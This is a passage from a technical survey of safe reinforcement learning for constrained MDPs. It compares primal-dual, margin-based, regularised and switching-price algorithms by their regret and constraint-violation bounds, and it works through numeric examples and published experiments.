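The factor $1/(\alpha - c^0)$ in the regret comes from the margins. A mixture of the best policy and the strictly safe one meets the tightened limit if the safe policy has weight $\varepsilon_k/(\alpha - c^0)$. The mixture's expected cost is then at most $\alpha - \varepsilon_k$, and it loses at most $H$ in reward when the safe policy is used. Tightening the limit therefore reduces expected reward by at most $H\varepsilon_k/(\alpha-c^0)$ per episode. The resulting regret bound is larger by a factor of $H/(\alpha - c^0)$ than the bound of order $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ that Liu and colleagues list for the algorithms of Efroni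 and colleagues. If the safe policy's expected cost is below the limit by only 1% of $H$, this factor is 100.

### The size of the constant

For $S = A = H = 5$, a slack of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formulas give $\delta' = 5\cdot10^{-6}$ and

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{3{,}125\,(L_k+1)}{\sqrt{k\,L_k}} .$$

The margin starts far above any possible cost and decreases slowly:

| Event | Episode |
|---|---|
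| Margin falls below 5, the highest possible cost of an episode | about 12 million |
| Margin falls below 1, the slack | about 330 million |
| Margin falls below 0.5, half the slack (this is $C$) | about 1.38 billion |

The paper describes $C$ as of order $H^4S^3A/(\alpha-c^0)^2$ times a logarithm. With the hidden constant set to 1, this is only about 10 million, so the order notation omits a factor of roughly 140.

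Suppose the limit is 1 and the safe policy has zero cost. The term $C(H-\alpha)$ is then about 5.5 billion, which is the trivial bound for the first 1.38 billion episodes, each exceeding the limit by the maximum of 4. The function $\sqrt K$ reaches 5.5 billion at $K \approx 3\cdot10^{19}$. A fairer comparison is with OptCMDP's leading term, which is about $280\sqrt K$ for a problem of this size with $N = 5$. Ignoring logarithms, this term exceeds the constant only after about $4\cdot10^{14}$ episodes. OptCMDP's bound also applies to the positive-part total.

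The constant reflects the method of proof more than the algorithm's behavior. In this example the account grows by at least $\varepsilon_k - 1$ in every episode, whatever the learner does. By episode one million the price is above 6,000. At any price above 10, the chosen policy's forecast cost is certain to be within the limit, and the price stays above 10 for about 1.3 billion episodes. During those episodes the choice of policy depends almost entirely on cost, and the learner can break the limit only through forecast errors. The proof does not use this fact and assumes the maximum excess throughout. The large margins mainly reduce reward, for which the proof allows a loss of up to $H$ in each of the first $C$ episodes.

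Because the margins more than offset the errors and the price, the upper bound on the signed total falls as $K$ grows and eventually becomes negative. With the numbers above and lower-order terms ignored, this happens after about $8\cdot10^{11}$ episodes.

### The guarantee in the two-action example

Like the dual method, OptPess-PrimalDual plays a deterministic policy in every episode, so in the two-action example it can only play fast or slow. Suppose the learner knows the example exactly, with $c^0 = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$. (The proof assumes at least two states and two steps, but the algorithm runs unchanged.)

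In the first episode the Lagrange multiplier is 0 and the learner plays fast. That episode's margin of about 20.8 pushes the multiplier far above 1, so the learner plays slow for roughly 12,400 episodes, until the multiplier falls back to about 1. After that, the learner switches between the two actions, which keeps the multiplier close to 1.

| Episodes | Fast episodes | Signed violation | Positive-part violation | Signed regret |
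|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | −4,999 | 0.5 | 4,999 |
| 100,000 | 31,200 | −18,800 | 15,600 | 18,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 437,000 | −63,000 | 218,000 | 63,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 49.3 million | −700,000 | 24.6 million | 700,000 |

The signed total never exceeds 0.5, so the theorem's guarantee holds with a small constant. The positive-part total still grows linearly, as the earlier lower bound for deterministic policies implies. For this example that bound is $(0.5K - R_K)/2$, or about 218,000 after a million episodes, which matches the table.

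Here the learner breaks the limit more often as training goes on. It does so only once in the first 12,000 episodes. When it starts switching, about 23% of its episodes are unsafe, and by episode one million about 47% are. The share rises towards one half as the margin shrinks. In their concluding remarks, however, Liu and colleagues say that the algorithm "violates constraints during initial episodes", which suggests that the breaches stop later.

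Decreasing margins can also help to control the positive-part total, as they do in the FlexDOME algorithm, but the policies then have to randomise.

### Triple-Q: a fixed margin without a model

OptPess-PrimalDual estimates every transition probability, which takes a table of order $HS^2A$ entries. A model-free method stores only a value for each step, state and action. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that means a million entries instead of a billion. In *Triple-Q*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2022) gave the first model-free algorithm for CMDPs that needs no simulator and has both sublinear regret and what they call zero constraint violation.

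The name refers to three quantities: a table of expected future reward, a table of expected future utility, and a "virtual queue" $Z$ that plays the part of the account $\lambda$. The algorithm divides the $K$ episodes into frames of $K^{0.6}$ episodes. Within a frame $Z$ stays fixed, and in each state the learner takes the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and $Z/K^{0.2}$ times estimated utility. Both tables start high and include a bonus for actions that the learner has rarely tried. At the end of a frame the learner resets both tables and updates the queue. Restated in terms of cost, the update is

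$$Z \leftarrow [\,Z + \bar v + \varepsilon\,]_+, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{8\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{K^{0.2}},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average estimated excess per episode in that frame and $\iota$ is 128 times a logarithm that grows with $K$. The frames exist because learning the values at a given price takes time. If the price moved after every episode, the tables might never catch up.

The margin is the same in every episode, so the margins add up to $8\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}\,K^{0.8}$, and the regret has the same rate:

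$$R_K = \tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4\sqrt{SA}}{\xi}\,K^{0.8}\Big).$$

For violation, the theorem gives an upper bound whose leading part is

$$\Big(\frac{4H\sqrt\iota}{\xi} - 5\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}\Big)K^{0.8}.$$

This is negative once $K$ is large enough, so the signed sum $S_K$ at the end of the planned run is at most zero, in expectation and with high probability. The theorem gives no such bound partway through the run.

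The learner does not need to know the slack, but the theorem requires the margin to be at most half of it, just as the analysis of OptPess-PrimalDual does from episode $C$ onwards. Because the margin shrinks only like $K^{-0.2}$, this condition is far more demanding:

$$K \ge \Big(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\xi}\Big)^5 .$$

For $S = A = H = 5$ and a slack of 1, the right-hand side is at least about $10^{49}$ episodes.

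Triple-Q also plays deterministic policies, so its positive-part total must grow linearly whenever only a randomised policy is optimal. Its breaches also come in long blocks. In the two-action example, once the learner has learned the values within a frame, it plays the same action until the frame ends. A frame lasts about 4,000 episodes when a million are planned.

Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), two of whom also worked on Triple-Q, acknowledge in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that the earlier algorithm is near-optimal only on average over many episodes and may be far from optimal in each one. Their successor algorithm, PRI, relies on the existence of an optimal policy that randomises in only a few places when there are few constraints. PRI runs Triple-Q on short stretches to find which actions it can discard, learns how to weight the few deterministic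 policies that remain, and then combines them into a single randomised policy.

PRI uses a fixed margin of $\log^2 K/\sqrt K$, which lowers the regret to order $H\sqrt K$ on problems that meet a separation condition, again with zero signed violation. Zhou and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm has either regret or signed violation of order $H\sqrt K$ on some problem of this kind. The guarantee for the final policy is stronger than the one for the learning phase, because with probability $1 - \tilde O(1/\sqrt K)$ the final policy satisfies the constraint on its own.

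### Safe posterior sampling: averaging over environments as well

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, replace optimism with random sampling. Their learner knows the rewards and costs and starts with a prior distribution over the unknown transitions, which are the same at every step of an episode. Before each episode it draws one transition model from its current posterior, finds the best policy for that model at the current price, and updates the account with a margin:

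$$\varepsilon_k = 5H^{1.5}\sqrt{S^2A}\;\frac{\ln(kSAH)+1}{\sqrt{k\ln(kSAH)}} .$$

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for OptPess-PrimalDual. Given the data so far, the sampled model has the same distribution as the true one, so the expected forecast errors stay below $H^{1.5}\sqrt{30S^2AK\ln(SAHK)}$ plus a constant. The margins add up to roughly $10H^{1.5}\sqrt{S^2AK\ln(SAHK)}$ and cancel the terms of order $\sqrt K$.

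The resulting constant is a bound on $\mathbb{E}[S_K]$, where the expectation is also over the prior. Slack in some environments can therefore offset excess in others, just as it can between episodes. If the signed total were 1,000 in a quarter of the environments and −1,000 in the rest, the average would be −500 despite the large violation in that quarter.

Kalagarla and colleagues state that the margin is at most half the slack from episode $80H^3S^2A/(\alpha-c^0)^2$ onward, but this expression omits the logarithm. For $S = A = H = 5$ and a slack of 1, it gives episode 1.25 million, where the margin is still about 2.6. The margin reaches 0.5 after about 38 million episodes.

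| | OptPess-PrimalDual | Triple-Q | Safe posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | order $1/\sqrt k$ | fixed, order $K^{-0.2}$ | order $1/\sqrt k$ |
| Regret, without logarithms | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(\alpha-c^0)$ | $H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{0.8}/\xi$ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/(\alpha-c^0)$, averaged over the prior |
| Violation bound | constant | zero for large $K$ | constant |
| Quantity it bounds | $[S_K]_+$ | $S_K$ at the planned $K$ | $S_K$ averaged over the prior |
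| Episodes until the margin is half the slack, for S = A = H = 5 and slack 1 | 1.38 billion | at least $10^{49}$ | 38 million |

Kalagarla and colleagues tested their method on a simulated media-streaming service. A device with a buffer of up to 10 packets chooses between a fast and a slow connection at each of 10 steps. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast connection at most 5 times per episode on average. The researchers multiplied the margins by 0.05 "to avoid excessive pessimism". Unscaled, the margin would be about 17.5 in the last of the 400,000 episodes, although the fast connection can be used at most 10 times in an episode. The proof does not cover the reduced margins, because they add up to much less than its bound on the forecast errors.

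In this test the method had much lower regret than DOPE, which relies on a known safe policy. A few early policies broke the limit while the Lagrange multiplier was still rising from zero, and the cumulative violation then stayed negative for almost the whole run. Kalagarla and colleagues conclude that the learner satisfied the constraint in almost all episodes, but a negative running total does not imply this, as the OptPess-PrimalDual run in the two-action example shows.

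## Primal-dual methods that bound positive-part violation

Safety margins lower the signed total but don't remove the oscillation, so the positive-part total can still grow linearly. Efroni and colleagues had left open whether any multiplier-based method could avoid this linear growth. Three algorithms from 2023 and 2024 do, and the last reaches the same order $\sqrt K$ as the linear program.

### A quadratic penalty on excess

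The ordinary Lagrangian charges the same price for every unit of cost, which is why all policies tie at the optimal price in the two-action example. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, broke the tie with the augmented Lagrangian, a device from constrained optimisation that makes the price rise with the excess. In episode $k$ their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, looks for the policy that maximises

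$$V_r^\pi - \frac{1}{2\eta_k}\big[\lambda_k + \eta_k\,(V_d^\pi - \alpha)\big]_+^2,$$

and then updates the price as the dual method does, $\lambda_{k+1} = [\lambda_k + \eta_k v_k]_+$. Differentiating the penalty shows that one more unit of cost is charged at $[\lambda_k + \eta_k(V_d^\pi - \alpha)]_+$, which for the chosen policy is exactly $\lambda_{k+1}$. The learner therefore responds to the price that its own policy is about to cause, whereas the dual method responds to the old price and overshoots.

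In the two-action example with a known model, the maximiser is

$$x = 0.5 + \frac{1-\lambda_k}{\eta_k},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With a step size of 0.01, the learner plays fast for 200 episodes, just like the dual method. The price is then exactly 1, and from that point on the learner plays $x = 0.5$ in every episode. Its positive-part violation stops at 100, against 2,550 for the dual method after 10,000 episodes. Larger steps now help as well. With a step size of 10, the learner plays $x = 0.6$ once and the optimal policy ever after, for a total of 0.1.

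In an unknown environment the algorithm uses lowered costs and plausible transitions, as OptCMDP does. With high probability it achieves

$$R_K^+ = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{SANH^4K} + S^2AH^3 + K'H\big), \qquad P_K = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{SANH^4K} + S^2AH^3\big),$$

where $K'$ is the length of a preliminary phase. The leading term is the same as for OptCMDP and contains no Slater gap.

The proof requires an upper bound on the optimal multiplier of the optimistic model in every episode, and therefore a policy that is strictly safe in that model. The preliminary phase ensures that such a policy exists. The learner must start with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, along with a lower bound on its slack $\gamma$, and play it until it can confirm the slack from its estimates. This takes on the order of $NSAH^4/\gamma^2$ episodes. For $S = A = N = H = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, that is about 312,500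 episodes, ignoring logarithms and assuming the learner has to confirm half the slack. The phase causes no violation, but the learner may lose up to $H$ in reward in each of its episodes.

The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. Backward induction cannot maximise the penalised objective directly, because a squared total is not a sum over steps. Müller and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the objective by its tangent at the current solution, solves the resulting MDP by backward induction, moves part of the way towards that MDP's solution and repeats. Coming within $\epsilon_k$ of the maximum requires solving on the order of $\eta_k I S^2AH/\epsilon_k$ such MDPs. In the proof, the multiplier may grow in proportion to $k$, because the estimated problem changes in every episode. The reward error in episode $k$ is then of order $k^2/\eta_k$, and keeping its sum over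 episodes to order $\sqrt K$ requires $\eta_k$ of order $k^{2.5}$, with $\epsilon_k$ of order $1/\eta_k$. The number of MDPs solved per episode therefore grows like $k^5$.

For $S = A = H = 5$, one constraint and constants set to 1, the hundredth episode after the preliminary phase would need about 6 trillion Frank–Wolfe iterations, whereas OptCMDP would solve one linear program with 625 variables. This is a worst case, and Frank–Wolfe may converge much sooner, but meeting the guarantee sacrifices the computational savings that were the reason for using multipliers. The paper describes its result as a partial answer to the open question.

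### Entropy and a shrinking price

A year later, Müller and colleagues kept the cheap updates of OptPrimalDual-CMDP and damped the oscillation by regularisation. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_d^\pi - \alpha) + \tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big), \qquad \mathcal H(\pi) = -\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \ln \pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

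The entropy $\mathcal H$ is largest for a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. The agent maximises $L_\tau$, so the entropy term pulls it towards randomising, while the price minimises $L_\tau$, so the quadratic term pulls the price towards zero. The price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\, v_k\big]_{[0,\Lambda]},$$

where the brackets mean that the result is cut off at 0 and at a cap $\Lambda$. The factor $1-\eta\tau$ makes the influence of old excess fade. The policy update is the exponential one from before, with $-\tau\ln\pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)$ added to the reward as a bonus for actions that the current policy rarely picks. Each episode still requires only an evaluation of the current policy for the reward, the entropy and each cost.

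To measure progress, the proof uses a potential function, the distance from the current policy and price to the solution $(\pi_\tau^\star,\lambda_\tau^\star)$ of the regularised problem:

$$\Phi_k = \sum_{s,h} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\tau^\star}(s_h = s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\tau,h}^\star(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{k,h}(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \tfrac12\,(\lambda_\tau^\star - \lambda_k)^2 .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $\tau = 0$ and the optimum $x = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$, the potential in the two-action example is exactly the quantity that stayed almost constant while the unregularised method circled the optimum. With $\tau > 0$ and a known model, it shrinks geometrically:

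$$\Phi_{k+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)^k\,\Phi_1 + \tilde O\Big(\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,C\Big),$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the problem and the cap.

The learner converges, but to the solution of a different problem. When the price settles between 0 and the cap, the update leaves it unchanged, so the excess must equal $\tau\lambda_\tau^\star$. A constraint that needs a positive price is therefore always violated slightly at the regularised solution. In the two-action example the solution satisfies

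$$x - 0.5 = \tau\lambda, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \tau\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

which for $\tau = 0.1$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.961$ and $x \approx 0.596$. With a known model and step sizes of 0.01, the learner starts at $x = 0.5$, climbs to about 0.87, falls to about 0.42 and is close to 0.596 after some 3,000 episodes. It then exceeds the limit by 0.096 in every episode. Over 10,000 episodes its positive-part violation is about 1,070, compared with about 1,400 for the unregularised method. Its signed violation is about 1,050, several times higher than before, because hardly any slack remains to offset the excess.

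Regularisation thus damps the oscillation but introduces bias. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 reduces the steady excess to 0.01, but the oscillation takes 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 to shrink by a factor of $e$.

### Where the exponent 13/14 comes from

A sublinear total requires $\tau$ to depend on the planned number of episodes. Müller and colleagues bound the excess of each policy by

$$[v_k]_+ \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \tau\Lambda + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big(\frac{H^2}{\xi} + \tau H\ln A\Big).$$

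The unusual last term comes from allowing several constraints. The earlier proof technique for regularised problems worked only for one constraint, and the new technique needs a cap far above the optimal multiplier. A large cap makes the middle term worse, so $\tau$ has to fall faster than $\Lambda$ grows. In an unknown environment, estimation errors also add a term of order $\eta\Lambda\sqrt K$ to the potential.

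The paper sets $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, $\Lambda = (H/\xi)K^{1/14}$ and $\eta = \xi K^{-5/7}/(H^2 I)$. These choices make the estimation term of order $K^{-5/7+1/14+1/2} = K^{-1/7}$, so its square root is of order $K^{-1/14}$, as are $\tau\Lambda$ and $1/\Lambda$. After the initial oscillations decay, each episode may still exceed the limit by about $K^{-1/14}$, and over $K$ episodes these violations may add up to about $K^{13/14}$, or roughly $K^{0.93}$. The same bound holds for positive-part regret.

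At $K = 10^6$, with constants set to 1, this comes to about 373,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. Halving the average excess takes 16,384 times as many episodes. In the two-action example, the prescribed $\tau$ for a million episodes is 0.139, and the regularised solution exceeds the limit by about 0.129 per episode. That excess alone adds up to 129,000. The unregularised method accumulates about as much by oscillating, at an average of 0.14 per episode, so the prescribed settings improve on this only in longer runs.

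The result was still the first proof that a primal-dual method whose updates need little computation can keep both positive-part totals sublinear in an unknown CMDP. Stradi and colleagues mention another primal-dual method, by Ghosh and colleagues, with positive-part violation of order $\sqrt K$, but its computing time per episode grows like $K^{1.5H}$. For five-step episodes and $K = 1{,}000$, that factor is about $3\cdot10^{22}$.

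### Simulations on random problems

Müller and colleagues tested the regularised method on randomly generated CMDPs with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. They drew the rewards, transitions and threshold uniformly at random, but built the constraint function from one minus the reward plus a little noise, so that earning reward would conflict with satisfying the constraint. A random constraint function would be almost uncorrelated with the reward over many state-action pairs, so an agent could usually satisfy the constraint with little loss of reward, and no oscillation would occur.

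The experiments compared four algorithms: the original primal-dual and dual methods and a regularised version of each. For each algorithm, the paper reports the best of six hyperparameter settings, averaged over five runs. The unregularised methods kept oscillating above and below the limit, so their positive-part totals kept rising. With regularisation, the oscillations shrank and the policies approached a safe optimum. The unregularised methods did better on signed totals, as in the two-action example.

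These results show that the oscillation also occurs in problems with several states and unknown transitions, and that regularisation can suppress it. They do not test the $K^{13/14}$ bound, because the researchers tuned the step size, the regularisation and the exploration bonus by hand. They report that the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the theoretical values. The comparison also omits OptCMDP, which has the better guarantee and would be easy to run on a problem this small.

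### A price with two values

Stradi and colleagues reached order $\sqrt K$ without regularisation. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, does not adjust the price gradually. After each episode it computes an optimistic estimate of the cost of the policy it has just played, and sets

$$\lambda_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the estimated cost is within the limit,}\\[2pt] \Lambda = \dfrac{H+1}{\xi} & \text{if it exceeds the limit.}\end{cases}$$

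With several constraints, each has its own price. The learner then makes a small change to its policy, using rewards minus priced costs.

With a known model, a policy's score at its own price is $V_r^\pi - \Lambda[V_d^\pi - \alpha]_+$. In the two-action example, $H = 1$ and $\xi = 0.5$, so $\Lambda = 4$ and the score is

$$x - 4\,[x-0.5]_+ = \begin{cases} x & \text{for } x \le 0.5,\\ 2 - 3x & \text{for } x > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

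It rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls to −1 at $x = 1$. The 50/50 policy is now the unique maximizer, whereas under any fixed multiplier it is either worse than another policy or tied with all of them. Slack adds nothing to the objective, because the multiplier is zero whenever the policy is within the limit.

The general argument is short. Suppose the rule for updating policies guarantees that the learner's total score over $K$ episodes is at most $B$ below that of any fixed policy at the same prices. The best safe policy scores at least $V^\star$ at any price, so

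$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big(g_k + \Lambda\,[v_k]_+\big) \le B .$$

An unsafe policy gains at most $\lambda^\star$ per unit of constraint violation, so $g_k \ge -\lambda^\star[v_k]_+$. Each term of the sum is therefore at least $(\Lambda - \lambda^\star)[v_k]_+$. Since $\lambda^\star \le H/\xi$, $\Lambda - \lambda^\star$ is at least $1/\xi$, so no term is negative. It follows that $P_K \le \xi B$ and $R_K^+ \le B$.

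The dual variable depends on the policy that the learner has just played, so the rewards used in the policy update change from episode to episode in no fixed pattern. CPD-PO therefore uses PO-DB, an existing algorithm for unconstrained problems whose losses may change arbitrarily. PO-DB updates the policy state by state with exponential weights and an exploration bonus, without solving a linear program.

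In an unknown environment, errors in the cost estimates can make an individual term slightly negative, but these errors also add up to order $\sqrt K$. The paper counts a state separately for every step at which it can occur. In the notation used here, its bounds are

$$R_K^+ = \tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4 I S\sqrt{AK}}{\xi} + \frac{H^5 I}{\xi}\Big), \qquad P_K = \tilde O\big(H^4 I S\sqrt{AK} + H^5 I\big).$$

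The Slater gap cancels out of CPD-PO's violation bound. For $S = A = H = 10$ and one constraint, the leading term is about $316{,}000\sqrt K$, a hundred times that of OptCMDP, and it exceeds the trivial bound $HK$ for the first billion episodes. The two algorithms' bounds have the same dependence on $K$, so CPD-PO reduces computation at the expense of larger constants. Stradi and colleagues report no experiments.

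A simplified run shows why the switching multiplier does not produce large oscillations. It uses the two-action example with a known model, plain exponential weights in place of PO-DB, a step size of 0.01 and a start at $x = 0.5$. This policy is within the limit, so the multiplier is 0 and $x$ rises to 0.5025. That exceeds the limit, so the multiplier becomes 4 and $x$ falls to 0.495. Two more episodes with the multiplier at 0 bring $x$ back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. One episode in four is unsafe, by 0.0025. The total violation over $K$ episodes with step size $\zeta$ is about $\zeta K/16$, which is $\sqrt K/16$ for $\zeta = 1/\sqrt K$. Smaller steps shrink this oscillation, unlike in the older primal-dual method, because the multiplier depends only on the current policy, not on past violations.

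The following table compares the methods in this example over 10,000 episodes, with a known model and step sizes of 0.01.

| Method | Signed violation | Positive-part violation |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 100 | 2,550 |
| Primal-dual | never much above 200 | about 1,400 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 100 | 100 |
| Regularised primal-dual, τ = 0.1 | about 1,050 | about 1,070 |
| Switching price, simplified | −12.5 | about 6 |

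CPD-PO requires the Slater gap as an input. Underestimating the gap is safe because it only raises the penalty coefficient, although the regret bound grows in proportion. If the input exceeds the true gap, the coefficient can fall below the optimal multiplier, and a policy can then gain more reward from violating the constraint than it loses to the penalty. The discussion of assumptions below covers later methods that don't need this input.

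### A price computed from current estimates

Pandit and colleagues take the idea of a memoryless Lagrange multiplier further in their work on constrained contextual bandits. Before each decision, their algorithm searches for the smallest multiplier that keeps the estimated cost of its next policy within the limit. The multiplier is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit without it.

The method builds on SquareCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts the loss and cost of every action by regression. At price $\mu$, action $a$ has the score $y_a$, its predicted loss plus $\mu$ times its predicted cost, and lower scores are better. With $A$ actions, every action except the best-scoring one gets the probability

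$$\frac{1}{A + \gamma\,(y_a - y_{\min})},$$

and the best one gets the rest. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours good scores over exploration. Raising $\mu$ never raises the estimated cost of the resulting policy, so repeated halving of an interval finds the right price. If the estimated cost jumps over the limit at that price, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the mixture meets the limit exactly. In the two-action example with known costs, both actions score the same at $\mu = 1$ and each gets probability 1/2, so the learner plays the best safe policy from the start.

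The dual variable is capped at $2/\xi$. The proof is similar to the one for CPD-PO and bounds positive-part violation over $K$ rounds by order $\sqrt{AK\,E}$, where $E$ is the total squared error of the regressions. The bounds on signed and positive-part regret are larger by a factor of $1/\xi$.

Pandit and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which a supervisor picks one ready-made controller per episode. In the first task, a simulated quadrotor must climb to 1 metre despite random disturbances. The supervisor sees the start state and the payload and chooses among six controllers. The fast ones track the target well but overshoot it, and the average overshoot must stay within 1.75 cm. In the second task, the supervisor sees the weather forecast and chooses one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building, to save energy while keeping average discomfort within 10 kelvin-hours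 a day.

The 6- to 9-fold reduction in positive-part violation mentioned earlier comes from ten runs on each task. The new method was compared with a primal-dual method and a virtual-queue method, which both set the constraint's multiplier from accumulated signed excess. On the quadrotor task, the new method's positive-part regret ended at 57, against 94 for the primal-dual method and 88 for the virtual-queue method. On the building task, the three methods had similar regret at first, and the new method had the lowest from about episode 7,000.

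The paper attributes the difference to two causes. First, the older methods start with a Lagrange multiplier of zero, which rises only after they violate the constraint. On the quadrotor, this initial phase lasted about 10,000 episodes and caused more than half of their violation, while the new method settled within 1,000 episodes. Second, their multiplier then kept oscillating about three times as widely as the new method's, and their policy violated the constraint about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building. These oscillations also explain the older methods' higher regret, since a multiplier that is too high makes the supervisor overcautious.

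In a further experiment on the building, where the optimal multiplier was 0.31, a cap of 0.1 was too low. The multiplier stayed at the cap and discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit, for the whole run. Energy use was below that of the best safe policy, so this run would have looked excellent on signed regret alone. With caps of 5 or 10, discomfort settled very close to the limit within about 2,500 episodes.

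A very small Slater gap mainly slowed learning. Tightening the quadrotor's limit to 0.5 cm, barely above the 0.44 cm that the most careful choices achieve, raised the cap to about 700. Regret after 20,000 episodes was 104, compared with 2 at a limit of 2 cm, and the average overshoot was still only within 0.05 cm of the limit.

These experiments use a bandit setting, where each episode contains one decision and the choice of controller does not affect later episodes. The algorithm also requires the frequency of each operating condition to compute the average cost. This was easy here because the conditions came from a known finite list. The paper leaves the extension to multi-step reinforcement learning for future work.

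### Guarantees for the final policy

Unlike CPD-PO, the regularised method has been shown to have last-iterate convergence, which means that the lost reward and the excess of the policy $\pi_k$ itself tend to zero, not only those of the average over episodes. Müller and colleagues proved this for known CMDPs with any number of constraints. Their method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates to bring both errors below $\varepsilon$.

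Lu and colleagues lowered this number considerably for discounted problems with a known model. They start from dual descent on an entropy-regularised problem. Without entropy, knowing the optimal price is not enough, because several policies tie. With entropy the best policy at each price is unique and randomised, so the method can compute a policy to deploy from the final price alone. In the two-action example this policy is

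$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which equals 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. The price has to be very accurate, though. With $\tau = 0.01$, a price of 0.99 gives $x = 0.73$.

Solving the regularised problem almost exactly for each Lagrange multiplier, and adding a shrinkage term to the multiplier update, takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ policy-gradient evaluations in total, up to logarithmic factors. Practitioners prefer to take one policy step per multiplier update. Lu and colleagues show that this still works if the multiplier changes slowly enough for a single step to keep the policy near the regularised problem's changing solution. It takes $\varepsilon^{-5}$ evaluations, or $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ if the learner first solves the problem accurately at the starting multiplier. With $n$ policy steps per multiplier update, it takes $\varepsilon^{-(2 + 3/2^n)}$ evaluations, which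 is $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ for two steps. Unlike most earlier results of this kind, theirs do not require the agent to have a positive chance of starting in every state.

These counts assume exact evaluation of each policy, so they measure computation, not exploration. Tran and colleagues prove that a learner that has to explore can bring both the lost reward and the excess of its final policy $\pi_K$ to at most order $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes in problems with finitely many states. The earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues gave about $\varepsilon^{-14}$.

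The improvement comes from the cap on the multiplier. Müller and colleagues let the cap grow like $1/\varepsilon$, which requires $\tau$ to be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Tran and colleagues fix the cap at $2H\ln(eA)/\xi$ and show that the regularised multiplier then stays strictly below it. The excess at the regularised solution is therefore exactly $\tau\lambda_\tau^\star$ for any constraint with a positive multiplier, as in the two-action example, and $\tau$ can be of order $\varepsilon$.

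| Result | Setting | Needed for error ε | For ε = 0.1, constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | known model | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates | $10^{10}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per price | known model | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ gradient evaluations | 100,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, one step after an accurate start | known model | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient evaluations | about 3,200 |
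| Lu and colleagues, inner problem solved accurately | known model | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations | 100 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | unknown model | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes | $10^{14}$ |
| Tran and colleagues | unknown model, finitely many states | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes | $10^6$ |

The bound of Tran and colleagues again has a large constant, with a factor of $(H/\xi)^6 H^{10}$, which is about $1.5\cdot10^{11}$ for $H=5$ steps and a gap of $\xi=1$. Their framework also covers problems with very many states, where a limited set of features describes the policy. The final error then has a floor proportional to the cube root of the error in representing the policy updates, so a representation error of 0.001 can leave a final error of order 0.1. In a small synthetic problem with 15,000 policy updates, regularisation made the final policies much steadier than those of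 an unregularised baseline.

A guarantee for the final policy does not limit the violation during learning. A learner that plays fast for 9,999 episodes and then switches to $x = 0.5$ ends with a perfect policy but a positive-part violation of almost 5,000. Conversely, a total violation of order $\sqrt K$ does not rule out a full-sized violation in the last episode. Someone who trains an agent in a simulator and then deploys one policy needs the guarantee for the final policy. If the agent learns on a real system, the bound on the total is needed instead.

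A bound on the error of every late episode gives both last-iterate convergence and a regret bound. Müller and colleagues prove an error of order $K^{-1/14}$ in each episode after the initial oscillations, which adds up to a total of order $K^{13/14}$. They therefore describe last-iterate convergence as stronger than a regret bound in general. However, the settings depend on $K$, so the policies of a single run approach the regularised solution for that $K$, and only runs planned to be longer end closer to the true optimum.

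The rate $\varepsilon^{-6}$ corresponds to a final error of $K^{-1/6}$ after $K$ episodes. Even if the error were this small in every episode, the total would be of order $K^{5/6}$. With constants set to 1, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, a hundred times the $\sqrt K$ of CPD-PO. FlexDOME, which combines regularisation with shrinking safety margins, has both a guarantee for the final policy and a much smaller positive-part total.

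## Zero violation in every episode, and near-constant positive-part totals

Every method described in detail so far may exceed the limit while it learns. A learner that starts with the right knowledge can avoid this altogether. Without that knowledge, the best it can achieve is a positive-part total that stops growing.

### Why zero violation needs a known safe policy

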